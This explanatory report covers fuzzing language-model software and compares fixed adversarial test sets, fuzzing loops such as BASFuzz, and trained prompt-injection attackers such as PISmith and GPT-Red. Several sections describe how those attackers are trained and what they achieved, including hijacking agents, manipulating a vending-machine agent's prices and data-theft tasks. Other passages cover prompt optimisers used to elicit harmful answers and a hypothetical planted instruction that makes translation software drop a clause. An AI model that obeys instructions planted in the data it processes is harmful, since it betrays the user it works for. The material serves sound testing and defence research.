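# Mutation-based fuzzing of language-model software: feedback loops compared with fixed adversarial datasets

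## What does it mean to fuzz software built on a language model?

Fuzzing tests software by running it repeatedly on generated inputs, many of them malformed or unusual, and watching for failures. Mutation-based fuzzing makes each new input by changing an existing one, and in its modern form it uses the result of each run to choose the next change. Security engineers have long used fuzzing to find crashes in ordinary programs. More recently, researchers have applied it to software built on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, translators and question-answering assistants. These models read text and produce text one small piece (a token) at a time.

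*BASFuzz* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which slight changes to the wording of a German contract led an assistant translating it into English to turn a clause that permits a party to terminate the contract into one that obliges it to. The changes were about as small as the difference between "in Fällen" (in cases) and "unter Bedingungen" (under conditions). The software didn't crash, and the English presumably read well enough. To catch this error before a customer does, a tester needs a way to find the wording that triggers it and a way to notice that the translation is wrong.

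### The parts of a fuzzer

A fuzzer starts from seeds, which are existing, usually well-formed inputs. For the translation assistant, a seed might be one clause from a real contract with an instruction to translate it. The fuzzer keeps its seeds in a seed pool, which can grow during testing. A scheduler picks the next seed and decides how many variants to make from it. Taking seeds in order and taking them at random are both common policies, according to *SLOPT* (2022). A mutation operator then changes the seed, for instance by flipping a bit in an image file or replacing a word in a contract with a synonym. The fuzzer runs the variant through the system under test, which here is the whole assistant: the model, the developer's instructions to it, and the code around both.

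An oracle then decides whether the response counts as a failure, while a feedback signal guides what the fuzzer does next, whether or not the run failed. AFL, a widely used fuzzer for ordinary programs, illustrates the difference. Zalewski's documentation for the tool, *american fuzzy lop*, describes a loop that loads the initial files into a queue, takes the next one, trims it as far as it can without altering the program's measured behaviour, and mutates it repeatedly. If a variant triggers a transition between parts of the program's code that no earlier input had triggered, AFL adds that variant to the queue. It does this even if the variant exposed no bug, because a further change to it may reach code that the original seed never would.

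*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) summarizes a large literature in one general algorithm with these same stages, and allows for tools that omit some of them. Radamsa, for example, mutates inputs but never updates anything in response to the results. Feedback is therefore optional in fuzzing generally, but a fuzzing loop in the full sense requires it.

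Programmers knew in the 1950s, long before fuzzing had a name, that random inputs were good at exposing errors, according to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026). Barton Miller set the first "fuzz" project for his graduate operating-systems class in the autumn of 1988, according to his project page at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He got the idea when a rainstorm disturbed a dial-up line and the stray characters crashed programs that should have handled them. For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989; journal version 1990), Miller, Fredriksen and So fed random characters to 88 utilities across seven versions of Unix. On the six versions where they tested more than one utility, between 24.5 and 33.3 per cent of the utilities crashed or hung. Their generator used no feedback. Later tools, of which AFL is the best known, added feedback from code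 coverage, a record of which parts of the program a run has executed. Google has run fuzzers on open-source projects since 2016, and by May 2025 the service had helped to identify and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* documentation. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) ran Miller's original tools and AFL++, AFL's successor, on ten Linux utilities that AI agents had rewritten from the manuals. The new versions were typically as reliable as the human-written ones, with fewer memory errors but more hangs.

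In this report, the language model is part of the system under test, whatever tool produces the mutations. A neighbouring field uses the same vocabulary, but its tool is the language model and its target is an ordinary program. In *Fuzz4All* (2023), a model writes test inputs for other software. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adds a model to AFL++ as an extra mutation operator.

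### What stops working

Fuzzing software built on a language model first loses the crash as a sign of failure. Miller and colleagues recorded each run as a crash, a hang or a success, and success meant only that the program had terminated normally. The contract mistranslation counts as a success by that standard, since a bad translation triggers nothing comparable to a crash. Crashes make a good oracle because few people dispute them, and *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) claims a near-zero rate of false alarms for Google's service.

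Users of ordinary fuzzers had already started looking for bugs that don't cause crashes. Zalewski suggests making a program abort on purpose when two arithmetic libraries give different results for the same input, or when an image library decodes the same picture several times and gets different results. Comparing outputs is also useful for testing language models, but checking that repeated runs match is not, because a working model can produce different outputs for the same input.

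Code coverage is also a poor guide for fuzzing a language model. A neural network is essentially a sequence of matrix multiplications with simple operations in between. As *TensorFuzz* (2018) points out, it will therefore often execute the same lines and take the same branches on quite different inputs, even though the numbers being computed differ a great deal. A fuzzer that keeps only inputs that reach a new branch would discard nearly every variant of the contract clause. Researchers have proposed other measures of coverage for networks, but many language-model fuzzers use the response itself as feedback. Xiao and colleagues score each translation by how many word sequences it shares with a reference translation. Their search favours changes that lower the score, and a score below a set threshold counts as a failure. The same score therefore guides the search and identifies failures, whereas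 AFL uses a separate signal for each. If the score is wrongly low for some kind of answer, the fuzzer will steer towards answers of that kind and then report them as bugs.

Text is also hard to mutate. Words are discrete, so a tester can't change a sentence by an arbitrarily small amount and watch the output drift. The perturbation space, the set of all variants that the operators and their constraints allow, is too large to test in full. If each of twelve words in a clause can stay as it is or be replaced by one of five synonyms, the clause has 6¹² variants, about 2.2 billion. Many of those variants will differ in meaning from the original. If the mutation operator replaces "may" with "must" in the source clause, the translation should change, so the change isn't evidence of a bug.

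Manès and colleagues define fuzzing as running a program on inputs drawn from a space that "protrudes" beyond its expected inputs, and they reserve "fuzz testing" for the search for security violations. A contract clause with one word replaced by a synonym is an expected input for a translation assistant, and a mistranslated clause need not be a security matter. Researchers who fuzz language models have kept the loop but no longer require unexpected inputs or a search for security violations.

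The same prompt can also produce different outputs from one run to the next. A language model chooses each token by a weighted random draw, and the temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, so in theory the output should repeat, according to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025). *The Great Pretender* (2026) tested this by sending each prompt ten times at temperature zero to two of Anthropic's models. Exact matches made up 98.5 per cent of outputs for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of the cause is that graphics processors carry out calculations concurrently. With some models, testers can't set the temperature to zero at all. GPT-5, for example, has no temperature setting for users, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

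The drift depends on how probable a token is. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several processors and batch sizes, and found that those near 0 or 1 barely changed between runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed enough to alter the text at temperatures above zero. If the model gives "may" a probability of 0.99 in the contract clause, a repeat run will almost always produce "may" again. If the probability is 0.55, a repeat run can turn the permission into an obligation even though the input hasn't been mutated.

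This makes a changed answer weak evidence on its own. The most useful figures are in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), but they are for small models that are now old. When the same input was repeated exactly at temperature zero, the share of distinct outputs was about 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. With perturbed inputs, the shares rose to 0.57 and 0.27. So rewording has an effect of its own, but a tester who runs each variant once will blame the rewording for some changes that a repeat would have produced anyway. Averages can hide this variation. In *Validating Formal Specifications*, three runs of GPT-5 on the same test-writing task all scored close to 96 per cent, but the number of valid test cases differed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and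 colleagues (2025) argue for oracles that combine the verdicts of several runs on the same input. This is sensible, but it multiplies the number of model calls.

Dobslaw and colleagues also find it difficult to define where the system under test ends and the input begins. The developer's instruction to the model ("translate the following German sentence into English") reaches the model as text, just as the user's contract does, but for the developer it is part of the product. Changing the instruction, the model or the temperature creates a new system that may behave differently. Xiao and colleagues mutate the instruction and the contract text together, which is realistic for a chatbot whose users write their own instructions. If an assistant's instruction is fixed, no customer could trigger a failure that depends on rewording it, though the developer might still want to know how fragile the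 wording is.

### How much the tester can see

Manès and colleagues sort fuzzers by what they observe of each run:

- A **black-box** fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs.
- A **grey-box** fuzzer, such as AFL, also collects cheap and partial information about the run, for example coverage, and gives up precision for speed.
- A **white-box** fuzzer analyses the program's internals, typically by working out which inputs would satisfy the conditions along a chosen path.

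For a language model, white-box access means access to the weights. A tester can use them to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the numbers that represent the input would change the output. Black-box access means the tester can only send text and read the text that comes back. The middle level is harder to define, but it could reasonably include an interface that returns token probabilities along with the text.

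Most testers have only black-box access, since companies tend to sell their models through an API, a remote interface that doesn't expose the weights. Xiao and colleagues add that even when the weights are public, the size of the models makes it impractical to work with their internals during testing. Large language models also run much more slowly than the programs that fuzzers usually test. Lu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 3,000 program runs a second for AFL++. A method for testing a language model therefore has to work within a query budget, a limit on the number of calls, and each wasted mutation uses up some of it.

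*Stateful Embedded Fuzzing with Peripheral-Accurate SystemC Virtual Prototypes* (2026) uses "black-box" for a fuzzer that works without any feedback from execution. Xiao and colleagues call their fuzzer black-box although a score from every response steers it. Their broader sense, which describes only what the tester can see, is the one that fits language models, because a black-box tester still has the responses and can learn from them.

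### What counts as a failure

People who say that a language model "failed" a fuzz test may mean one of three things. The first is instability, where a harmless rewording changes the substance of the answer, as in the contract clause. Xiao and colleagues use the term "adversarial robustness" for resistance to this failure. The name is slightly unfortunate because, as they acknowledge, such inputs can come from ordinary users with no ill intent. To show instability, a tester has to compare two answers, or an answer and a reference, and have some assurance that the rewording was harmless.

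Another kind of failure is an unsafe answer, in which the assistant produces something its developer meant it to refuse. An input that causes this is called a jailbreak. One response is enough to show the failure, provided that someone has written down what the assistant must not produce. The mutated input does not have to keep the meaning of the seed, so there are far fewer restrictions on the mutations.

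The remaining kind is prompt injection, in which the software follows instructions that someone has planted in the data it processes. Suppose a contract contains a sentence telling the translation software to leave out a clause. The software should translate that sentence like any other. If it drops the clause, it has treated someone else's text as an instruction from its user. The English translation may still be fluent and inoffensive, so a check for unsafe content would pass it. Dobslaw and colleagues mention prompt injection as something testers can best assess with a set of targeted inputs.

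A result for one of these gives little information about the others. An assistant may refuse every improper request and still turn permissions into obligations. Researchers also test for fairness and factual accuracy, which need different oracles.

The type of task matters as much as the type of failure. In an understanding task the software picks from a fixed set of labels: it marks a review as positive or negative, or a contract clause as a permission or an obligation. In a generation task it writes free text, such as a translation or a reply. Xiao and colleagues state the search for an unstable answer as a small optimisation problem:

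minimise Δ(I, I′) over all I′ in C(I), subject to F(I) ≠ F(I′)

Here I is the original input, C(I) its perturbation space, Δ the size of the change and F the software. In words, the tester looks for the smallest permitted change that alters the output. When the output is a label, the condition on the right is what a tester wants, because relabelling a clause from "permission" to "obligation" is plainly a change in meaning. When the output is free text, almost any mutation satisfies the condition, and at a temperature above zero the output may change even if the input doesn't. In a trial by Xiao and colleagues, fuzzers designed for understanding tasks lost between 14 and 85 per cent of their effectiveness on generation tasks. They ran the trial to motivate their own tool, but the direction of the result is plausible. "The tenant may terminate the lease" and "the tenant is entitled to end the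 lease" mean the same thing, while "the tenant must terminate the lease" differs from the first by only one word and is wrong.

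## How does a fuzzing loop differ from a fixed test set and from a trained attacker?

Instead of using a fuzzing loop, a developer who wants to find inputs that break a translation assistant could download an existing file of difficult sentences or train a second model to write them. Xiao and colleagues divide existing tools along roughly these lines into generation-based, learning-based and mutation-based fuzzers. The names are not very informative, since tools in all three families generate inputs and many of them mutate something. The families differ in when information about the system under test enters the process and in what the tester still has at the end.

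| Family | Information from the system under test | When the method adapts | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation-based (a fixed adversarial set) | None, though the authors may have tuned the inputs on older systems | Only when someone writes a new edition | The inputs, which anyone can run again |
| Learning-based (a trained attacker) | The outcome of many trial inputs, sometimes with much more detail | During training, and in some designs during testing too | Model weights that can write inputs for new seeds |
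| Mutation-based (a fuzzing loop) | The response to each variant | During testing, usually afresh for each seed | The failing inputs |

### Inputs written in advance

A generation-based tool produces its inputs offline from rules or templates fixed beforehand, then runs them as a batch. Xiao and colleagues mention one that tests content-moderation software by making eleven kinds of change to characters, words and sentences. Other researchers publish the inputs themselves. AdvGLUE, for example, is a collection of language-understanding questions altered to mislead models. Another collection, BOSS, covers five language tasks, each with one ordinary dataset and three datasets of a different kind of text.

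Fixed sets give every system the same inputs, an advantage that Xiao and colleagues don't dwell on. If one assistant fails on 4 per cent of a set and another on 9 per cent, the comparison is straightforward. A loop produces different inputs for each system, so a higher success rate could mean a weaker system or a luckier search. A developer can also rerun a fixed set after every change to the product and see which answers have changed.

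### Attackers trained in advance

A trained attacker is a language model whose weights developers adjust, usually by reinforcement learning, until it writes inputs that make the system under test fail. In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes an input and the developers run it. If a check finds that the system failed, the attacker receives a reward, and an update to its weights makes similar inputs more likely. Most recent work concerns prompt injection, where success is relatively easy to check because the software either carries out the planted instruction or doesn't.

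The aim, as *PIPETTE* (2026) describes it, is to train one attacker across a whole set of tasks instead of optimising a separate injection for each. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, write this as an optimisation problem, which in simplified form is:

maximise over φ the average of r(z, p), where the attacker with weights φ writes p after reading z

Here z is a test case, which consists of the user's task, the document the software will read and the instruction to plant in that document. The injection is p, and r is 1 if the software obeys the injection and 0 otherwise. A fuzzing loop searches among variants of one input, then starts over on the next input. Training an attacker searches for a single set of attacker weights that must work for every test case.

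Methods for training attackers differ in how much information they require. Yin and colleagues assume only black-box access for PISmith. The generator in *Learning to Inject* (2026) learns from whether the software carried out the injected action and whether it also finished the user's original task. The second signal is mainly available to someone who controls the test environment, such as the software's developer.

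An attacker run inside a company can get far more feedback. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against its own browser agent, an assistant that clicks and types on web pages for a user. The attacker sends a draft injection to a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It revises and retests the draft several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI doesn't show those reasoning records to users, and it expects this private access to help its attacker stay ahead of outsiders. It reports that the attacker steered the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, using some strategies that its human testers hadn't found. The post includes a demonstration but no success rates, so it's hard to tell how often the attacks worked.

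*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports the compute used to train a later attacker from the same company, which was about as much as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. The attacker was trained through self-play, in which it and several defender models train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and a defender earns one for resisting and completing its original task. Another attacker, trained alone, did well against the defender it had trained on but did worse against others and was more likely to settle into one style of attack, though the paper gives no figures for this.

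Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, without special training as an attacker, succeeded about as often as the human competitors when it had to submit an attack without querying the target first. It did better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. They also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

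In a smaller experiment with ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stopped making progress while GPT-Red continued. This is consistent with training mattering mostly for hard targets, though ten tasks with three runs each is thin evidence. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may come up with scenarios and kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

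University researchers have trained much cheaper attackers. In *PISmith*, Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker on 100 examples from a single question-answering dataset. They tested it on 13 benchmarks, with ten candidate injections for each case, and reported higher success rates than for any of the seven methods they compared it with. Those methods included fixed templates, search methods and other trained attackers.

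### Methods that fit none of the families neatly

The categories are harder to separate when a language model does the mutating. In PAIR and TAP, two well-known methods for finding jailbreaks, a helper model reads the target's last answer and writes a new attempt. PAIR arranges this as a conversation and TAP as a branching tree. Nobody trains the helper, so anything it has learned about the target exists only in the text of the exchange and is lost when that text is discarded. These methods are fuzzing loops with a language model as the mutation operator, and Yin and colleagues accordingly class them as search. Xiao and colleagues apply the distinction less strictly. Their examples of learning-based fuzzers include a jailbreak tool built from ready-made OpenAI assistants and document retrieval, which, from their description, doesn't train an attacker either.

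Prompt optimisers are a harder case. Developers normally use them to improve an application's instructions automatically. The optimiser proposes a new instruction, scores the results and proposes another. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) instead used three of them to seek more dangerous answers to 150 harmful requests from two public sets. The requests stayed fixed, and the optimisers changed only the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction to the model, to raise a danger score between 0 and 1 that GPT-5.1 assigned to each answer.

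The mean score for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, rose from 0.09 to 0.79 with the most effective optimiser. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet it rose from 0.05 to 0.35. These scores are not success rates, and only 25 of the judge's verdicts were checked by hand. The result also has limited bearing on an assistant whose system prompt the public can't edit. The method resembles a fuzzing loop in that the weights never change, but it is closer to a trained attacker in that it produces a single prompt that works across many requests and can be reused without further work.

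GPT-Red is a hybrid because it keeps querying the defender after training. To test whether such queries help, Wallace and colleagues used an attacker with fixed weights and compared a series of attempts, each informed by the last, with the same number of independent attempts. The informed series succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries. In a separate comparison, GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of calls to the defender. Training and feedback during testing therefore seem to help separately, so a tester with enough money would want both.

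Developers can also keep a benchmark's scenarios and regenerate its attacks for each release. OpenAI does something close to this. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to attack each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the same competition scenarios, and its success rate fell steadily, to below 4 per cent for GPT-5.6. Regenerating the attacks avoids testing a model on the exact attacks it has seen before. However, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and trained earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, so some of the decline must come from the models getting used to this particular attacker.

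In the same project, Wallace and colleagues turned a trained attacker's output into a fixed adversarial set. They ranked a collection of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. Likewise, the failing inputs a fuzzing loop finds in one release can become regression tests for the next.

### What each approach costs in queries

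A simple model makes the trade-offs easier to see. Suppose a tester has n seeds, and count only calls to the system under test.

- A fixed set costs one query per input, so n in total.
- A loop costs q queries per seed, so qn.
- A trained attacker costs C queries to train and k per seed afterwards, so C + kn.

The trained attacker's total is C + kn, and the loop's is qn. If q is larger than k, the trained attacker's total is lower once the number of seeds, n, exceeds C/(q − k).

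Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 100,000, q is 200 and k is 10. The attacker then needs fewer total queries than the loop once there are more than 100,000/190, or about 526, seeds. For 1,000 seeds, the loop would need 200,000 queries, the attacker 110,000 and the fixed set 1,000.

Two of these numbers are at least plausible. Xiao and colleagues report between 149 and 287 queries per successful test on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, depending on the source language. This is only a rough stand-in for q, which counts queries per seed. Ten is also the number of candidates that the *PISmith* attacker writes for each case. The figure for training is a guess, because Wallace and colleagues describe theirs in compute, which doesn't convert into queries.

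The answer is quite sensitive to q. The title of the paper that introduced PAIR refers to jailbreaking "in twenty queries". If a loop really needs only 20 queries per seed, the same attacker breaks even only after 10,000 seeds, and a team testing a single product may never use that many.

It matters even more whether the tester incurs C once or repeatedly. If a team tests 100 seeds per release, then with the illustrative numbers, an attacker that keeps working on new releases becomes the more economical option at the sixth release, when the total passes the break-even point of 526 seeds. If the team has to retrain the attacker from scratch for every release, it never becomes more economical, because each release uses only 100 seeds.

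The evidence that trained attackers can be reused is fairly encouraging. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained an attacker against one version of GPT-5.6 and then ran it on six other models without further training. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 47.3 per cent of cases against GPT-6-Luna and 35.5 per cent against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2. Some extra training against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised the success rate on that model to 82.3 per cent. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tests reuse across goals instead of models. Training improved its attacker's performance even on goals that were absent from training, under scoring rules that became available only at test time. A realistic budget would probably have a large initial C and a smaller top-up for each new system.

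The model leaves out how many failures the queries produce. Suppose, again for illustration, that 2 per cent of a fixed set's inputs cause failures. Finding each failure then takes 50 queries on average. A loop that uses 200 queries per seed and succeeds on 70 per cent of seeds needs about 286 per failure. The fixed set needs fewer queries per failure as long as it still finds any, but it can stop finding them. When Wallace and colleagues reran the competition's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, the only apparent success was a grading error, so more runs of that set would find nothing.

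Other costs are missing too, such as the labour of writing a fixed set and the expense of running the attacker. That expense is unlikely to be negligible for GPT-Red, which is a descendant of GPT-5.5.

### How good is the case for mutation?

Xiao and colleagues argue that mutation-based fuzzing, their own approach, is the best choice for language-model software because it needs neither extra training nor stored data and adapts to the software's behaviour. They say that fixed test sets become outdated as models change and may leak into training data. Learning-based fuzzers, they argue, are slow because the tester has to run the fuzzer's neural network alongside the system under test, and a weak generator often can't produce inputs that challenge a stronger model. They add that such fuzzers converge slowly and generalise poorly.

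The argument about fixed sets isn't backed by a measurement. Xiao and colleagues compare their fuzzer with other attack methods, but none of these baselines is a fixed adversarial set. They could easily have included one, because they also test text classification, the kind of task for which AdvGLUE-style sets exist, and one query per input would have added little to the study. In their closest experiment, which tests transfer, they ran failing inputs found on one model unchanged on another, and between 49 and 90 per cent still caused failures. If anything, that suggests stored inputs can stay useful for longer than the argument implies.

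Xiao and colleagues measured learning-based fuzzers as taking more than 300 minutes to generate a single valid test case. That figure comes from two methods published in 2020, both of which replace words with suggestions from BERT, a small language model by current standards. These methods have little in common with GPT-Red or *PISmith*, because they aren't trained to attack a particular system and they search for a good substitution one seed at a time. They could just as reasonably be called mutation-based fuzzers with a neural mutation operator. Xiao and colleagues' own tool also runs a language model beside the system under test, to check that replacement words are close in meaning, so the complaint about running two networks at once partly applies to it too.

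The slowest methods tested were population-based searches, which keep a pool of candidates and improve it over generations. These aren't learning-based, and they took more than 500 minutes per successful test. Xiao and colleagues list an earlier tool of this type, one of their own, among the mutation-based fuzzers. The timings therefore give no reason to prefer one family over another, though they show that some searches designed for small networks are too slow for large ones.

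Xiao and colleagues then excluded every method that averaged more than 180 minutes per successful test. This rule makes sense for a team with a release date, but it leaves the slow methods' success rates out of the main comparison. A slow method might still be worth running overnight if it breaks seeds the others can't.

The objection about speed mostly doesn't apply to modern trained attackers. Writing ten candidate injections with a 4-billion-parameter model should take seconds or minutes, not five hours. *PISmith* instead criticises search methods for needing a lot of computation, because they have to optimise every case separately at test time. That criticism is fair, but it leaves out the computation needed to train the attacker, which is most of the total for a few dozen seeds.

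The objection about weak generators has more substance, and *Climbing the Hill* shows why. The training method behind *PISmith* has the attacker write a group of K injections for each test case and learns from the difference between those that worked and those that didn't. If all of them fail, there is no difference to learn from. When each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is:

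1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With groups of eight, about 57 per cent of groups are informative when the success rate is one in ten, but fewer than 1 per cent are when it is one in a thousand. When Yin and colleagues trained attackers directly against two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, the attackers had nothing to learn from and finished with a success rate of zero. RL-Hammer, another established method, did no better.

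They overcame this without a bigger attacker by training the same 4-billion-parameter model against a sequence of increasingly robust targets. They chose each target so that the model already had some success against it when that stage of training began. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases, the trained attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8 per cent of cases against Luna and 45.0 per cent against Terra. A small generator can evidently attack a much stronger model successfully, which Xiao and colleagues doubted.

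However, the method depends heavily on which models are in the sequence. When the sequence began with GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-5-nano, success against Luna fell from 87.5 to 1.4 per cent. Skipping Luna cut success against Terra from 45.0 to 1.6 per cent. If no suitable intermediate model exists, the procedure stops. Results from the GitHub part of the benchmark, which supplied the training cases, also raise the headline figures. The attacker beat Terra in 58.3 per cent of cases there, compared with 31.7 per cent in the shopping part.

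These results contrast with GPT-Red's success rate of below 4 per cent against GPT-5.6. They don't contradict it, because the scenarios differ, the *Climbing the Hill* figures allow ten attempts, and Wallace and colleagues give one number for GPT-5.6 without separating its versions. But a model's resistance to the attacker that helped to train it is a poor guide to its resistance to other attackers.

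Trained attackers also tend to repeat themselves. In *PISmith*, Yin and colleagues describe how standard training reinforces the few injections that happen to work, so the attacker produces more and more similar ones and stops exploring. They reward variety whenever it drops too low and give rare successes extra weight. According to *PIPETTE*, other recent methods discourage injections whose wording is too similar. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many different defenders helped. A tester who wants to know the different ways an assistant can fail should check for repetition before trusting a large count of failures.

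None of these projects has attempted Xiao and colleagues' task, which is to find unstable answers. Training an attacker for it would require a reward that penalises every rewording that changes the seed's meaning, and a reliable way to detect those changes. A trained attacker might then manage the task easily. *PISmith* comes closest to a fair comparison of trained attackers and search methods because it runs both on the same benchmarks, but those benchmarks all test prompt injection.

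## How does one loop get from a seed to a failing test?

BASFuzz is a useful example because Xiao and colleagues publish its formulas and settings. BAS stands for beam-annealing search, which combines two standard search methods. In the main experiments, BASFuzz tests a language model that translates Czech, German or Russian into English. BASFuzz takes one sentence and the instruction to translate it, replaces words one at a time, and stops when the translation scores badly enough.

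### Scoring a translation

BASFuzz's feedback signal, the score for word sequences shared with a reference translation, is called BLEU. For each length n from one to four words, let pₙ be the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference. The calculation counts no sequence more often than it appears in the reference, so a translation gains nothing by repeating a correct word. Then:

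BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the translation is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the translation and r that of the reference. BLEU therefore lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reference is "the tenant may terminate the lease at any time" and the translation has "must" instead of "may". Eight of the nine words match, as do six of the eight word pairs, four of the seven three-word sequences and three of the six four-word sequences. The sentences are the same length, so there is no length penalty and BLEU is about 0.66. Xiao and colleagues count a failure only when BLEU falls below 0.2, a threshold they take from earlier work on testing translation software. This mistranslation would therefore pass, even though it is the kind of error they use to introduce their tool.

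A search needs a score that changes in small steps to distinguish slightly better variants from slightly worse ones. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*, advise against scores such as exact match, which stay the same for most variants and then drop suddenly. BLEU changes more gradually, but it multiplies the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference, so a translation with no matching four-word sequence scores zero unless the implementation smooths the counts.

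### From a sentence to a list of substitutes

BASFuzz first joins the instruction and the sentence into one text. It never changes stop words, which are frequent function words such as "the", "into" and the German "und".

Skipping stop words shrinks the perturbation space. With ten substitutes for each word, a 20-word input has 11²⁰ variants, about 7 × 10²⁰. If eight of the words are stop words, 11¹² variants remain, about 3 × 10¹². The paper gives the reduction as (1 − ρ)ⁿ, where ρ is the share of stop words among n words, but in this example that would be a factor of about 27,000, when the true factor is over 200 million. The filter also limits which changes BASFuzz can make. It couldn't make the whole change between "in Fällen" and "unter Bedingungen" in the contract example itself, because the prepositions "in" and "unter" are stop words.

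Next, BASFuzz decides which words to change first. It masks each remaining word in turn with a marker for an unknown word, runs the result, and records how far BLEU falls:

dᵢ = BLEU(original input) − BLEU(input with word i masked)

The words with the largest d come first. The published formula also multiplies d by a softmax weight, which is e^d divided by the sum of e^d over all the words. The weight doesn't change the order, because d·e^d rises with d above −1 and d can't go below −1. The ranking takes one query per word, and BASFuzz computes it only once, so it doesn't reflect later changes to the text.

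This procedure can replace the words that define the task. If the tool masks "English" in the instruction, the model may translate into the wrong language. That translation would have almost nothing in common with the reference, so "English" would rank near the top. If BASFuzz then replaced "English", the model could carry out a different request correctly, and BASFuzz would record a failure.

The substitutes come from the Open Multilingual WordNet, a database that links words in dozens of languages by meaning. For each word, BASFuzz retrieves synonyms, near-synonyms, and terms that are one step broader or narrower. "Vehicle", for instance, can become "transport" or "car". An embedding model then turns the word and each candidate into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the tool compares them by cosine similarity:

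sim(w, s) = (v_w · v_s) / (‖v_w‖ × ‖v_s‖)

It keeps the ten closest candidates (K = 10) with no minimum similarity, so if a word has only three good substitutes, seven poor ones can stay on the list. The formula also encodes each word separately from its sentence, so the embedding of "bank" can't show whether the sentence is about money or a river.

Some check on meaning is necessary. *ABFS* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an earlier tool, gives an example in which a model changed its label for a piece of financial news from positive to negative. One of the changes to the text replaced "boosting" with "dampening", so the new label may well have been right.

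### Searching the variants

BASFuzz works through the ranked words, one per round. The simplest method would be greedy search, which tries every substitute for the current word, keeps the best one and moves on. Greedy search takes little compute but can miss good combinations, because it discards substitutes that do little damage by themselves but might do a lot once the next word has changed.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the k best texts instead of one, where k is the beam width. In each round it makes every permitted change to every text in the beam, scores the results and keeps the best k. With ten substitutes per word, a round takes 10 × k queries, so a wider beam searches more thoroughly but takes more queries.

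Simulated annealing deals with the same problem by sometimes accepting a change for the worse. It always accepts an improvement. It accepts anything else with probability:

p = exp(Δ/T)

Here Δ is the change in the score, which is negative when the candidate is worse, and T is a temperature unrelated to the model's own temperature setting. T starts high, so the search often accepts worse candidates. As T falls, it accepts them less often, until it accepts little except improvements.

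BASFuzz applies this rule to every variant before it can enter the beam. Since the aim is to damage the translation, Δ is the original's BLEU minus the variant's. In round t, counting from zero, the temperature is:

T(t) = 1 / (1 + 0.3 ln(1 + t))

With these settings the rule rejects very few variants. A variant whose translation scores 0.05 higher than the original's, which is a step in the wrong direction, still passes with probability 0.95 in round 0 and about 0.92 in round 10. The probability would take more than 10¹⁸ rounds to fall to one half, and BASFuzz has only one round per word.

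The rule is also lenient because BASFuzz compares each candidate with the original seed, whereas ordinary annealing compares it with the current state of the search. If the search has already lowered BLEU from 0.6 to 0.3, a variant that raises it back to 0.55 still counts as an improvement, so BASFuzz always accepts it.

The beam width starts at 2 and can vary between 2 and 6. BASFuzz calculates each variant's share q of the total BLEU, then the entropy of those shares, H = −Σ q ln q, and finally a new width:

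new b = max(2, min(6, b × (1 + H/6), b + 1))

This formula can't narrow the beam, although Xiao and colleagues write that it widens the beam when entropy is high and narrows it when entropy is low. H is never negative, so b × (1 + H/6) and b + 1 are both at least b, and so is the result. Only a separate step lowers b, by subtracting 1 when the best variant so far takes a place in the next beam.

The paper also interprets entropy backwards, taking high entropy as a sign that the variants differ and low entropy as a sign that they have become alike. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal, which happens when all the scores are the same. Four variants with identical BLEU give H = 1.39, while scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 give 0.92. If the rule has any effect, it uses more queries when the variants score alike.

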